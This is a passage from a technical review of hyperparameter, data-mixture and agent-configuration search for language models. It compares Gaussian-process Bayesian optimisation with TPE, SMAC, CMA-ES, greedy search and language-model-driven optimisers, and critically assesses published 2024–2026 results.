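where N is the number of weights and D is the amount of data. On two new models, with 4 and 12 billion weights, the learning rate from this formula gave better results than µTransfer on two tests of general knowledge.

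The comparison covers only one family of models. If every size ran with every learning rate, the 28 runs needed to obtain the formula used about 90% as much computing as the 12-billion-weight model. A team with 2 units would have just enough for that, but most of the saving in computing comes from reusing the formula for later models. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a similar formula, the Step Law, which also covers batch size.

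Researchers disagree about why µP helps. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, attribute nearly all of its advantage to the embedding layer, which turns pieces of words into vectors. In standard training this layer's learning rate is too low, and raising it in proportion to the network's width made training much smoother. But when Zhou and colleagues tuned that layer separately, they found almost no gain over a single learning rate for the whole network. Their models send each piece of text through only part of the network, which may explain the difference. Chickering, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GQA-μP*, add that the correct rules can be hard to derive for a new architecture.

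A team with a reliable rule for setting the learning rate has little reason to tune it with a Gaussian-process search. The search is more useful for choosing the data mixture for a new collection of text, because no comparable rule gives the best mixture.

### Searching for a data mixture

The shares in a data mixture must add up to 1, so a mixture of five sources has four free parameters. Yen and colleagues searched over mixtures of five sources and reached their best result 2.6 times as fast as Hyperband and 3.3 times as fast as random search. The scores came from a neural network trained to predict the results of their 472 stored runs, because training a new model for every trial would have taken too much compute. Neither Hyperband nor random search could use smaller models, so the comparison shows the benefit of using them as proxies more than the benefit of a Gaussian process.

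Chen, Ouyang and colleagues also used stored runs. These runs trained models with 1 million, 60 million and 1 billion weights on the Pile, a public collection of text, and they measured compute in proportion to model size. The multi-fidelity search found the best data mixture for the largest model after 7.73 units of compute. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation needed 24, and the best of the other methods needed 45.

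Their second test mixed 17 sets of instruction-following examples to train models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. The multi-fidelity search found the best mixture 4.4 times as fast as the methods without a Gaussian process, but there were only 76 stored mixtures to choose from at the largest size, and the choice made little difference. Searching with the 7-billion-weight model led to an average score of 59.35, compared with 59.19 when searching with only the smallest model. The mixture with the best average score was also among the worst on one programming test, so the average is a poor guide for a team that cares about programming.

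In *MixAtlas*, Wen, Salekin and colleagues (2026) at Apple and the University of Washington trained new models on images and text instead of looking up scores. One search used 50 proxy runs to set the shares of five types of task in the training data, and another used 200 to set the shares of ten kinds of image. The proxies had 0.5 billion weights, and the final models had 7 billion. The table gives average scores on ten benchmarks. RegMix used the same number of proxy runs but fitted a regression to them instead of using a Gaussian process to choose them.

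| Final model and search | Equal shares | RegMix | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, task types | 46.7 | 46.5 | 50.7 |
| Qwen2-7B, image kinds | 37.2 | 40.1 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, task types | 49.8 | 52.5 | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, image kinds | 41.0 | 46.8 | 47.2 |

The Gaussian process came first every time, but its lead shrank on the newer Qwen2.5. In the last row, it lost to RegMix on six of the ten benchmarks and won on average only because of a document-reading test, without which it would be 2 points behind. The Gaussian process's individual scores for image types are almost identical for the two final models, including 36.48 on the same benchmark both times. That would be surprising for two separately trained models, so those two rows need confirmation, and the results for task types are more convincing.

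All these searches assume that a mixture good for a small model is also good for a large one. On the Pile, runs with 1 million weights were enough to find the best mixture for a model a thousand times larger. But Yen and colleagues found that the best mixture for their data changed with model size. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) warns that very small proxies become inaccurate for mathematics and code because they have not trained enough to learn these skills. If those skills matter, it is safer to run fewer, larger proxies.

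A surrogate may not be necessary here either. Tan, Wu and colleagues train only one proxy model in *Fast Data Mixture Optimization via Gradient Descent*, adjusting its data mixture and weights together.

### Settings that give a different result each time

Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty, because two runs with identical settings can produce very different policies. A team that can afford only one final run needs settings that work reliably as well as on average. Che, Tseng and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimization for Risk-Aware AutoRL*, therefore maximise

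average return − α × variance of the return,

where the variance is across repeated training runs and α sets how much it counts. One Gaussian process models the average and another models the variance.

Estimating a variance requires repeated runs, but running every configuration 20 times would waste most of those runs on poor settings. Their method starts with two runs of each new configuration. It adds more, up to 20, only while an optimistic estimate for that configuration is above a cautious estimate for the best one so far.

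Che and colleagues tested the method on 19 tasks, using 512 configurations per task and 50 stored runs of each. It had the best average rank of the four methods, 1.79. Versions with a fixed 2 or 20 repeats ranked 2.37 and 2.42, and an ordinary confidence-bound search ranked 3.42. Its lead over the two-repeat version was not statistically significant. The ordinary search had to run every configuration 20 times and was scored with a variance penalty that it did not try to reduce, so its last place is not surprising. The new method did worst on a group of tasks where few configurations worked at all, because it kept rerunning mediocre ones.

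The choice of α also depends on the units of the reward, as Che and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose α = 1, configuration A has an average return of 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and configuration B has an average return of 90 with a standard deviation of 3. A scores 100 − 100 = 0 and B scores 90 − 9 = 81, so B wins. If every reward is ten times smaller, A scores 10 − 1 = 9 and B scores 9 − 0.09 = 8.91, so A wins. The team should therefore fix the scale of the reward before choosing α.

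### The edge of divergence

If the learning rate is too high, training diverges, meaning the loss grows instead of falling. Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, found that the boundary between the rates that work and those that don't is much more complicated than a simple threshold. He trained a network of 272 weights with millions of combinations of two learning rates, one for each layer, and coloured each combination by whether training converged. He then zoomed in on the boundary about 50 times, doubling the magnification each time, and new detail kept appearing over more than ten powers of ten. The same happened in all six versions of the experiment, which included other types of network and training on small random batches.

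The fractal dimension D measures how much of the plane such a boundary fills. A smooth curve has D = 1, and a boundary that fills the plane has D = 2. If we can control the learning rates only to within a distance ε, the area where we can't predict the outcome shrinks in proportion to ε^(2−D). For a smooth curve, halving this area takes twice the precision. With D = 1.55, one of the values that Sohl-Dickstein measured, it takes almost five times the precision.

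A smooth surrogate cannot fit such a boundary, because however close two configurations are, one may converge and the other diverge. If diverged runs are recorded with a large loss, fitting may produce a very short lengthscale, as it does with large crash penalties, or it may treat the jumps as noise, which is less harmful.

The problem is confined to the boundary. Further inside the stable region, the parabolas of Zhou and colleagues are smooth enough for a Gaussian process. But Sohl-Dickstein points out that the best settings are typically near the edge, so a search tends to move towards it. Treating divergence as a crash keeps the extreme losses out of the surrogate. Before an expensive run, it is also sensible to repeat the chosen settings with several random starting points and to prefer a slightly lower learning rate. A rate that is a little too low reduces performance somewhat, but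 divergence can waste the whole run.

It is less clear how much the fractal matters for large models. Torkamandi (2025), in *Mapping the Edge of Chaos*, found similar boundaries in a small language model with 95,973 weights. However, he counted a run as converged only if its loss settled below a chosen value, so parts of his boundaries may separate slow from fast training. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) produced fractal boundaries by adding ripples to a smooth loss, once the ripples were strong enough to make it non-convex. Large networks also have non-convex losses and may well have such boundaries too.

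### What the laboratories have published

DeepMind's account of AlphaGo gives the most detail about how a leading laboratory used the method, but it covers the settings of a game-playing search. Google's optimisation service, Vizier, also uses Bayesian optimisation. Stenger and colleagues report that Vizier has tuned more than 70 million problems, but this figure does not show whether any of them were training runs for Google's main language models.

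The laboratories have published less about how they tune frontier language models. Chen, Ouyang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that developers still relied on heuristic exploration. They quote Google's first Gemini report, which calls the best data mixture an open question, and Meta's Llama 3 report, which describes adjusting the mixture to improve benchmark scores. Neither passage names a search method. *Decouple Searching from Training* describes many teams running mid-sized proxy experiments. These sources do not establish whether a laboratory has used a Gaussian process to tune the training of a frontier language model.

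## Tuning the configuration of language-model agents

Few organisations train large models, but everyone who builds an agent on one has to configure the agent. The model's weights stay fixed, so a trial only requires running the agent on a set of test tasks and recording the fraction solved, often with the cost.

### The search space

Brookes, Voskanyan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Excellence*, divide an agent's configuration into four parts: the prompts, the tool descriptions, the choice of model for each role, and numbers such as the sampling temperature and time limits. Limits on steps and retries also belong in the last group. One agent they tuned, which solves mathematics problems, has only two roles, a solver and a grader, but it has 12 prompts and more than 20 other parameters. They estimate that it has more than 10²⁰ possible configurations.

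A Gaussian process needs a distance between configurations, and much of this space has none. Numbering nine models from 1 to 9 would imply that model 1 resembles model 2 more than model 9, although the order is arbitrary. Some settings matter only if another has a certain value. For example, the number of web pages to read has no effect on an agent without a search tool. One choice can also fix several settings at once. In the system of *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (2026), having the agent solve problems by writing programs also sets its list of tools and its token limits. Prompts are even harder to compare, because they can be any length and changing one word can matter more than rewriting a paragraph.

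### Kernels for categories

A simple kernel for categories counts the choices on which two configurations differ. If c and c' are two lists of choices, then

k(c, c') = s² × ρ₁^[c₁ ≠ c'₁] × ρ₂^[c₂ ≠ c'₂] × …,

where each exponent is 1 if the two choices differ and 0 if they match, and each ρ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent has a planner and a solver, and both values of ρ are 0.6. Two teams with the same planner but different solvers have a correlation of 0.6, and teams with nothing in common have 0.36. A trial therefore gives information about every team that shares one of its models. A fitted ρ close to 1 means that the choice hardly affects the score, as a very long lengthscale does for a number. To include numerical settings, one multiplies this kernel by an ordinary one.

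A setting that is sometimes irrelevant needs a kernel that ignores it at those times. For the number of web pages to read, one can use

k = ρ + (1 − ρ)m,

where m is an ordinary kernel between the two numbers if both agents have the search tool, 1 if neither has it, and 0 if only one does. An ordinary kernel would treat two agents without the tool as different whenever their unused numbers differed, and the search could waste trials on telling them apart.

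### How many tasks a comparison needs

If an agent solves half of 100 independent tasks, its score has a standard error of √(0.25/100), or 5 percentage points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of 7.1 points. Suppose the true success rates are 2 points apart. For a difference of 2 points to be statistically significant at the 95% level, the number of tasks n for each configuration must satisfy

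1.96 × √(0.5/n) = 0.02,

which gives about 4,800. Even then, the test would detect a true difference of 2 points only half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 9,800 tasks each.

Running both configurations on the same tasks helps, because the tasks that both solve or both fail no longer add noise. Let a be the fraction of tasks that only the first configuration solves, and b the fraction that only the second solves. The difference in success rates is a − b, with a standard error of

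√((a + b − (a − b)²)/n).

The number of tasks then depends on how often the two configurations disagree.

| Tasks that only one configuration solves | Tasks needed to separate rates 2 points apart |
|---|---|
| 50% (no better than separate tasks) | 4,800 |
| 30% | 2,880 |
| 10% | 960 |
| 4% | 380 |

A search should use the same tasks in every trial, because an unusually hard set then lowers all the scores by a similar amount and barely changes their order. If two configurations typically get different results on 10 of 100 tasks, the noise relevant to comparing them is about 2.2 points per score instead of 5, and the surrogate should use the smaller figure. The search may favour configurations that happen to suit those 100 tasks, so the final comparison needs new tasks.

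Agents also behave randomly, which limits how much pairing helps. Suppose a configuration solves half the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Two runs of this configuration disagree on 18% of tasks, so comparing it with a similar one takes about 1,700 tasks. Running every task five times reduces this to about 350 tasks, which is useful when good tasks are scarce, but each configuration still needs about 1,700 runs.

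Reusing stored replies saves money because configurations that share a component often send it identical requests. *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* stores replies for this reason. However, a stored reply never changes, so repeating a configuration no longer shows how much its score varies.

### Describing each model by numbers

The kernel for categories treats every model as equally different from every other, so it can't be used to distinguish a promising untried model from a poor one. *MALBO* (Sabbatella, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Milano-Bicocca, instead describes each model by five numbers: its scores on benchmarks of general knowledge, programming and science, and the prices of its input and output text.

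The thesis tuned a team of agents on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches and other tools. The search chose among ten models for each of three of the team's five roles: a manager that plans the work, a search agent, and a reformulator that writes the final answer. That gives 1,000 possible teams, each described by 15 numbers.

One Gaussian process modelled accuracy and another modelled cost. A single team is rarely best on both objectives, so the search looks for the Pareto front, which contains every team that no other team beats on one objective while at least matching it on the other. The acquisition function estimates how much a trial would enlarge the area of the accuracy–cost plane that the front covers. Suppose the area extends to an accuracy of 0 and a cost of $1. A team with 40% accuracy at $0.20 covers 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. A second team with 50% accuracy at $0.60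 adds only the part not already covered, 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04.

The optimiser proposes 15 numbers that may not match any real models, so the software replaces each role's numbers with those of the nearest real model. The resulting team may have a much lower rating than the proposal. There are only 1,000 real teams, so a computer could rate them all directly and avoid this step.

The search tested 15 random teams and then 15 that the optimiser chose, each on ten questions. Average cost fell by 45.6% between phases, from $0.49 to $0.27 per trial. Average accuracy went from 24.7% to 22.7%, which is not a significant change. The optimiser therefore learned to avoid expensive teams, but this was probably easier than improving accuracy because it had the prices as inputs.

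The thesis claims that a mixed team matched the 50% accuracy of the best single-model team at 65.8% lower cost. But the optimiser did not find this team. Only three of the 30 teams reached 50%, and all three came from the random phase. The evaluation also used only ten questions, which is far too few to rank the teams. A score of 50% has a standard error of 16 points, and one question separates 50% from 40%.

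Sabbatella infers from the fitted lengthscales that the manager's general-knowledge score affects accuracy most. But benchmark scores can be a poor guide to how a model performs in a role. In *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report*, Hua, Karne and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in every pairing of planner and solver on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 74.8% on a separate science benchmark and Kimi K2.5 scored 72.7%, so a surrogate that relied on that score would predict that they plan about equally well. With Opus as the solver, accuracy was 70.0% when Kimi was the planner and 31.7% when Opus was. As planner, Opus often answered from memory instead of passing the question to the solver, which had the search tools. Across all nine planners, with Opus still as the solver, the correlation between the planner's science score and accuracy is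 −0.59.

### Searching for a prompt

*InstructZero* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) searches over ten numbers instead of searching over text directly. A random matrix expands these numbers into a soft prompt, a set of vectors that enters a language model in place of words. Vicuna, an open model, receives the soft prompt with five examples of the task and writes an instruction in ordinary language. ChatGPT then follows that instruction on 20 validation examples, and its accuracy is the score.

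Two very different soft prompts may produce nearly the same instruction, so distance between soft prompts is not a good measure of similarity. The kernel corrects for this by using the answers that the instructions produced:

k(p, p') = l(p)ᵀ L⁻¹ S L⁻¹ l(p').

Here L contains the ordinary kernel values between the soft prompts tried so far, and l(p) contains those between p and each of them. S contains the similarity of ChatGPT's answers under each pair of instructions. For two soft prompts that the search has already tried, the formula returns exactly their entry in S. Far from all of them, l(p) is close to zero, so the model's uncertainty also falls to zero, whereas with an ordinary kernel it would be highest there. As printed, the formula therefore does not encourage the search to explore far from its earlier trials.

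InstructZero had the highest accuracy of three methods on all 32 test tasks. The second method used the same models but drew the same number of soft prompts at random, so its lower accuracy is good evidence that the search helped. The third had ChatGPT write the instructions. A score from 20 examples has a standard error of up to 11 percentage points, but the final comparison used separate test examples. InstructZero needs access to the internals of the model that writes the instructions, but not of the model that follows them. *Use Your INSTINCT* (2023) keeps the soft prompt but replaces the Gaussian process with a neural network.

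Another option is to convert existing prompts into vectors with standard embedding software. *GRAPE* (2026) searches 5,014 mathematics prompts this way, using vectors of 128 to 768 numbers. After each step, it has to move to the nearest prompt in the collection, which may limit its progress. *Embedding by Elicitation* (Lin, Letham and colleagues, 2026) objects that a surrogate cannot learn much about a space with thousands of dimensions from a few dozen trials. The vectors also capture many differences between texts that don't affect the agent's performance.

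Their alternative, ReElicit, asks a language model to name a few features that might explain the scores so far, such as how strictly a prompt controls the answer's format. The language model rates every tried prompt from 0 to 1 on each feature without seeing its score. A Gaussian process models the score as a function of these ratings. The acquisition function then picks a promising set of ratings, and the language model writes a prompt to match them. ReElicit proposes new features after every batch and keeps the set that best predicts scores left out of the fit.

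Lin and colleagues tested this on ten tasks with 30 trials per search and 30 repeats. ReElicit had the best overall results among five methods that received only each prompt's total score. The other four also used language models to write prompts but had no Gaussian process or other surrogate. The result supports combining a language model with a Gaussian process, but it doesn't show that ReElicit is better than other Gaussian-process methods.

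They also prove a bound on the loss in score that inaccurate features can cause. If a prompt is within δ of the best according to the features, its true score is within δ + 2BLη of the best possible. B is a limit on the objective's norm, L measures how sensitive the kernel is to changes in the features, and η is the largest error in any prompt's features. The bound shows why accurate features matter, but like SafeOpt's guarantee, it depends on B, which nobody can set reliably.

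### Comparison with other searches

Hua and colleagues also compared several search methods, including Bayesian optimisation built on BoTorch, a software library whose standard surrogate is a Gaussian process. They first ran every combination of models on about 200 tasks per benchmark, so they knew the best score available. They repeated each search 50 times. The table gives average accuracy.

| Benchmark | Combinations | Best available | Bayesian optimisation | Random search | Matrix UCB-E (20% of runs) |
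|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 9 | 74.8% | 72.4% | 68.6% | 73.9% |
| BFCL (using software tools) | 9 | 70.0% | 69.3% | 67.1% | 69.9% |
| HotpotQA (research questions) | 81 | 74.3% | 73.3% | 72.3% | 73.5% |
| MathQA (mathematics) | 81 | 98.8% | 95.4% | 98.2% | 98.4% |

On the first two benchmarks, Bayesian optimisation tried five models and random search tried only three, so Bayesian optimisation's lead there means little. On the other two, both methods tried about 20 combinations. Bayesian optimisation was 1.1 points ahead on HotpotQA and 2.8 points behind on MathQA.

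Bayesian optimisation did surprisingly badly on MathQA. Each team had one model that answered and another that checked the answer. The nine best teams all used Opus to answer, and no other team scored above 94.6%. A random search of the same length includes at least one of those nine teams about 94% of the time. The Bayesian average of 95.4% suggests that most of the Bayesian searches never tried any of them. A different way of encoding the models might have helped.

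Matrix UCB-E did best by running only a few tasks at a time. It always continues with the combination that has the highest value of

average score + √(a/n),

where n is the number of tasks that the combination has run and a is a constant. Poor combinations receive few further tasks, while the Bayesian search ran every combination on the full set. A Gaussian process could use short trials too, as DeepMind's did with 50-game trials of AlphaGo, so part of the gap comes from the length of the trials.

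A search may not be worthwhile for spaces this small. Running all 81 combinations cost $52 on HotpotQA and $124 on MathQA. The top two teams on HotpotQA were also only 1 point apart, which is too small a gap to rank them reliably on 199 tasks.

### Evolving the whole agent

Evolutionary search doesn't need a measure of distance between configurations. It keeps a group of configurations, alters or combines the good ones, and discards the rest. Artemis, a commercial product from TurinTech, uses language models to make the changes, so an altered prompt still makes sense. Brookes and colleagues, most of whom work at TurinTech, applied Artemis to four agents.

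| Agent's task | Measure | Before | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming | Problems solved | 66% | 75% | 0.10 |
| Speeding up software | Performance score | 0.891 | 0.981 | < 0.005 |
| Advanced mathematics | Tokens per problem | 12,033 | 7,330 | < 0.000001 |
| Advanced mathematics | Problems solved | 82% | 76% | 0.027 |
| Primary-school mathematics | Problems solved | 59% | 81% | < 0.001 |

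The largest gain in accuracy came from an agent with a small model and simple prompts. The search for its configuration used only two generations of three configurations and 50 problems, and the table gives the result on 300 problems. The programming agent improved by 9 points, but the search took 411 hours and the gain may be due to chance. On advanced mathematics, part of the saving came from token limits that stopped the agent from finishing the problems that needed the most tokens.

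These results show that rewriting vague prompts can help a great deal, but not that evolution is better than a Gaussian process, because Brookes and colleagues did not compare the two. Artemis offers both, and can evolve several versions of each component before using Bayesian optimisation to find the best combination. This is sensible because the Gaussian process then has to choose only among a few versions of each text. With five versions of each of four prompts, there are 625 combinations, and the kernel for categories applies directly.

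### When the best configuration depends on the task

The best configuration for one kind of work can be poor for another. Hua and colleagues found that Qwen3 Next 80B tied with Opus for first place on BFCL, at 70%, and cost 32 times less, but was 24 points behind on GPQA. The prompts Artemis found for speeding up software raised the score on one project, requests, from 36.1% to 43.3%, but slightly lowered it on another, pylint.

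A separate search for each kind of task would multiply the number of trials. If numbers can describe the tasks, a contextual model can share information between them. Stenger and colleagues count this variant among those most relevant to control. The surrogate predicts the score from the configuration θ and a context z, such as the length of a bug report, with the kernel

k((θ, z), (θ', z')) = k₁(θ, θ') × k₂(z, z').

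With squared-exponential kernels, a noise-free trial of a configuration in one context removes 37% of the variance in its score in a context one lengthscale away. After the search, the agent can look up the configuration with the best predicted score for each new task. The step limit might be 20 for a short bug report and 60 for a long one.

If the tasks are separate categories, a multi-task model replaces k₂ with a table of covariances:

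k((θ, t), (θ', t')) = B(t, t') × k₁(θ, θ').

B(t, t') measures how closely the scores on tasks t and t' vary together across configurations. Each task can have its own average, so one may be much harder than another, but the same configurations must tend to do well on both. The parameters must also mean the same thing in each task. For example, the choice of a second model is not the same parameter if that model checks answers in one agent and searches documents in another.

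Sharing information between GPQA and BFCL is enough to rule out the weakest of the nine models early, but not to choose among the best. The models' scores on the two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.80, so knowing a model's GPQA score removes about 64% of the variance in its BFCL score and reduces the standard deviation from 14 points to about 8.

The correlation can also be negative, as it was between science scores and planning for Opus. A search that pooled those two tasks could favour Opus as the planner, although it was the worst choice. A multi-task model can avoid this by estimating B from the scores, but B has 55 entries for ten tasks, and each estimate needs configurations that have run on both tasks. It therefore makes sense to run a dozen varied configurations on both tasks before combining two searches, to check whether the same ones do well.

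## Choosing between Gaussian processes and other optimisers

When Hua and colleagues searched 81 combinations of models on each of two benchmarks, a Gaussian process beat random search on one benchmark and lost to it on the other. Other optimisers model the past trials differently or not at all, and some now use a language model to choose the next trial. No optimiser is best on every problem, but the comparisons published in 2026 give a fair idea of where each one works.

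### How the rivals choose a trial

Random search ignores earlier scores. If 5% of the search space is good enough, 59 random trials have a 95% chance of including a good configuration, however many parameters there are. If only 1% is good enough, as on the walking robot Fox, the same chance requires 299 trials. Sobol points improve on random search most when there are few parameters. Both methods can run all their trials at once.

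The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) splits the past trials into a small group with the best scores and a large group with the rest. It estimates how common each parameter value is in each group, then favours values that are much more common in the best-scoring group. Suppose 8 of the 10 best trials used the training method Adam, compared with 12 of the other 30. The ratio for Adam is 0.8/0.4 = 2, and for the alternatives it is 0.2/0.6 = 0.33, so the next trial will probably use Adam. TPE works for categories as well as numbers, and for parameters that matter only when another is switched on. But the simplest version treats each parameter separately, so it can miss two values that only work together.

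SMAC replaces the Gaussian process with a random forest, a collection of decision trees. Each tree groups the trials by yes-or-no questions, such as whether the learning rate is above 0.01, and predicts the score of a new setting as the average score of the trials in the same group. The forest's prediction is the average of the trees' predictions, and the spread of those predictions measures its uncertainty. A tree can fit an abrupt change in score that a smooth kernel would blur. However, the trees may all make similar predictions in a region without any trials, so the uncertainty doesn't reliably grow with distance from the data.

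CMA-ES draws a group of configurations from a normal distribution, moves the centre of the distribution towards the best of them, and stretches the distribution along the directions that brought improvement. It uses only the order of the scores, so an enormous loss has the same effect as any other loss ranked last. It needs many trials because, with 14 parameters, the matrix that describes the distribution's shape has 105 separate entries, while the usual group has only 11 configurations.

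A language model can propose configurations directly from a description of the problem and a list of past scores. LLAMBO (2024) also uses the language model as the surrogate, to predict each candidate's score. *Reproducibility Study of: Large Language Model Bayesian Optimization* (Rychert, Spagnolo and Posashkov, 2025) repeated the LLAMBO experiments with an open model, Llama 3.1 70B. SMAC's random forest predicted scores most accurately and the Gaussian process gave the most reliable uncertainties, while the language model was overconfident. However, when the language model was given a description of the problem, its first configurations were better than random or Sobol points.

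Finally, a language model can edit the training code itself, making changes that a list of parameters wouldn't include, such as adding a new kind of layer.

### Fourteen settings of a small language model

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, March 2026) compared nine methods for tuning the training of a language model with about 50 million weights. The 14 parameters included the network's depth, the batch size and four learning rates. Each search used five-minute trials and had 24 hours of training on one graphics processor, and each method ran with three random seeds. The score is the number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. The starting configuration scored about 0.991.

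| Method | Bits per byte | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid of CMA-ES and Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 17% |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 11% |
| Code editing by Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 5% |
| SMAC | 0.9778 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 16% |
| Code editing by Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9814 | 12% |
| LLAMBO with Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9862 | 48% |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 56% |
| Direct proposals by Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9904 | 1% |

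Ferreira and colleagues write that code editing by Opus falls short of TPE, but the difference of 0.0002 is only about a tenth of its standard error, so the two are tied. The hybrid leads TPE by just over two standard errors, which is promising, though three seeds are too few to be sure.

They also conclude that avoiding memory failures mattered more than testing varied configurations. In the table, however, the method that failed least often came last, and SMAC came close to TPE despite failing in more than a third of its trials. Each failure took less than 30 seconds, so failures used little of the search time. The number of trials and the failure rates imply that every search in the table completed about 250 to 290 usable trials, and random search had only 11% fewer than TPE. Random search probably did worse because it didn't use earlier results to choose new configurations. Failures would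 matter much more if each one took as long as a successful trial or damaged a machine.

The direct proposals had a different weakness, in that the search barely left its starting point. With each parameter rescaled to run from 0 to 1, consecutive trials were only 0.057 apart on average, compared with 0.58 for CMA-ES. These proposals came from a fairly small open model with its reasoning mode turned off. The experiment used Opus only for code editing and the hybrid, so it does not show how well a frontier model would choose the 14 values by itself.

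In the hybrid, CMA-ES proposes a configuration for every trial. On 30% of trials, the language model receives the proposal, the current distribution and the recent results, and may substitute its own configuration. In one case it changed a batch size of 61 to 64, which suits the hardware better, and switched to a form of attention that uses less memory. CMA-ES then updates its distribution from the result as usual. When Qwen3.5-27B controlled 80% of the trials, the score was 0.9902, much worse than with CMA-ES alone.

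The test included no Gaussian-process method, so it cannot show whether one would have beaten TPE. The set-up would also have put a standard one at a disadvantage, because Ferreira and colleagues recorded every memory failure as a score of 100, about a hundred times a normal score. The toy example with crash penalties showed that a jump of that size can ruin a smooth surrogate.

### A language model that directs a Gaussian process

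*Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues, Meta and RWTH Aachen University, July 2026) describes Sara, a language-model agent with access to a Gaussian-process program called lenz. Before each trial, Sara can get predictions from lenz, a measure of how well the surrogate fits, or a proposed configuration within chosen bounds. Sara can also switch the acquisition function or narrow the search range. It decides which configuration to run and may reject the one lenz proposes.

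The comparison included Ax, a standard tool that uses a Gaussian process, as well as LLAMBO and the hybrid method from Ferreira and colleagues. All the language-model methods in the table used Claude Opus 4.8. The figures are median simple regrets over ten repeats, so lower is better. On the reaction and classifier-training tasks, the language-model methods also received a written description of the problem.

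| Problem | Sobol | Ax | LLAMBO | Hybrid with CMA-ES | Sara |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hartmann, 6 parameters | 1.22 | 0.012 | 1.08 | 0.28 | 0.011 |
| Ackley, 10 parameters | 19.3 | 4.3 | 17.4 | 11.7 | 4.0 |
| Ackley, 20 parameters | 20.3 | 6.5 | 17.7 | 15.1 | 7.4 |
| Buchwald–Hartwig reaction | 80.7 | 7.4 | 38.8 | 66.9 | 0.3 |
| Heck reaction | 64.3 | 2.3 | 24.6 | 39.0 | 0.7 |
| Classifier training (Dionis) | 12.5 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 15.6 | 2.6 |

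Hartmann and Ackley are standard test functions, and the language models were not told which functions they were optimising. Sara did about as well as Ax on them, and LLAMBO did little better than Sobol points. On the reactions, LLAMBO started well but stopped improving far from the best yield, while Ax improved slowly and Sara did well both early and late.

Sara's advantage on the reactions came mainly from the description. Without it, Sara improved at about the same rate as Ax. Ax never had this information, although a chemist could have used the same knowledge to narrow Ax's search range or choose its first trials. The reactions were also formulas that the researchers had modelled on known chemistry, so textbook knowledge was likely to guide the search well, though it may do so less reliably for a real reaction.

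The hybrid with CMA-ES, which performed best in Ferreira and colleagues' test, did badly here. Brunzema and colleagues suggest that its warm-up phase, in which CMA-ES works alone, kept it from adapting early. This delay matters less in a search of more than 300 trials.

To measure what the Gaussian process contributed, the researchers also ran Sara without predictions or proposals from lenz. This version could still write its own programs, and it sometimes built a simple surrogate in Python. On Hartmann and Ackley it was less reliable than the full system, but some runs suddenly began to improve much faster. Its written reasoning showed that this happened because the language model had recognised the test function from the scores, even though the researchers had renamed the parameters and moved the optimum.

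Benchmarks that a language model can recognise are a poor test of how well it searches. Brunzema and colleagues therefore added random functions that could not have been in its training data. The full system was clearly better on those with 12 and 16 parameters. But they drew these functions from a Gaussian process, exactly as the surrogate in lenz assumes. The result is good evidence that a surrogate helps when its assumptions hold, but real objectives may fit them less well.

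Sara can also change the problem during a search. In one demonstration, it was minimising a model's loss under a compute limit when its instructions changed to mapping the trade-off between loss and compute. Sara made compute a second objective and kept all the earlier trials. An engineer could do the same by hand, so the benefit is convenience rather than fewer trials.

### Whether a greedy search is enough

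A simpler approach uses no surrogate. In *Greedy Is a Strong Default* (March 2026), Li had Claude Opus 4.6 read the results of the current best configuration and propose a change. The search kept the change if the validation score improved, and stopped after two consecutive rounds without improvement. More elaborate rules, such as sometimes accepting a worse configuration, brought no benefit and took two to three times as many trials.

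| Task | Parameters | Greedy search, mean of 3 runs | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier for census data | 12 | 0.9314 after about 13 trials | CMA-ES, 0.9317 after 50 |
| Fine-tuning a small language model | 8 | 0.924 after about 9 trials | TPE, 0.922 after 20 |
| Image classifier | 16 | 0.852 after about 8 trials | Random search, 0.855 after 30 |

These are good results for so few trials, but the differences in the final scores are too small to rank the methods. On the language-model task, for instance, a difference of 0.002 is about two of the 872 test examples. The study also compares about 13 greedy trials with 50 trials of CMA-ES, without showing how well CMA-ES had done after 13. The greedy method's clearest advantage was on the image classifier, where none of its trials failed badly, compared with 60% of the random trials and 33% of SMAC's.

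Most of the improvement came from the first proposal, which suggests that the language model was mainly applying well-known good settings. Li acknowledges that the experiments cannot separate reasoning from memory. On the census data, CMA-ES found an unusual configuration that no greedy run came near. A greedy search is therefore likely to struggle on a new robot, for which no good settings have been published. Li did not test a Gaussian process.

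In *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?*, Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues (2026) tested a language-model search, using Claude Haiku, on eight tabular datasets with five seeds each. The search started from a sensible default configuration, as such searches often do. The table gives the best cross-validation accuracy found so far.

| Trials | 1 | 5 | 12 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
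| Language model | 88.7% | 89.0% | 89.1% | – |
| Gaussian process | 86.3% | 88.3% | 89.3% | 89.9% |
| TPE | 86.7% | 88.7% | 89.5% | 90.1% |
| Random search | 83.7% | 88.2% | 89.2% | 90.0% |

The language model's early lead came from the default configuration, which scored 88.7% before the model proposed anything. When random search started from the same default, the lead shrank to 0.2 points after two trials and disappeared by the fifth. A fair comparison therefore starts every optimiser from the same configuration.

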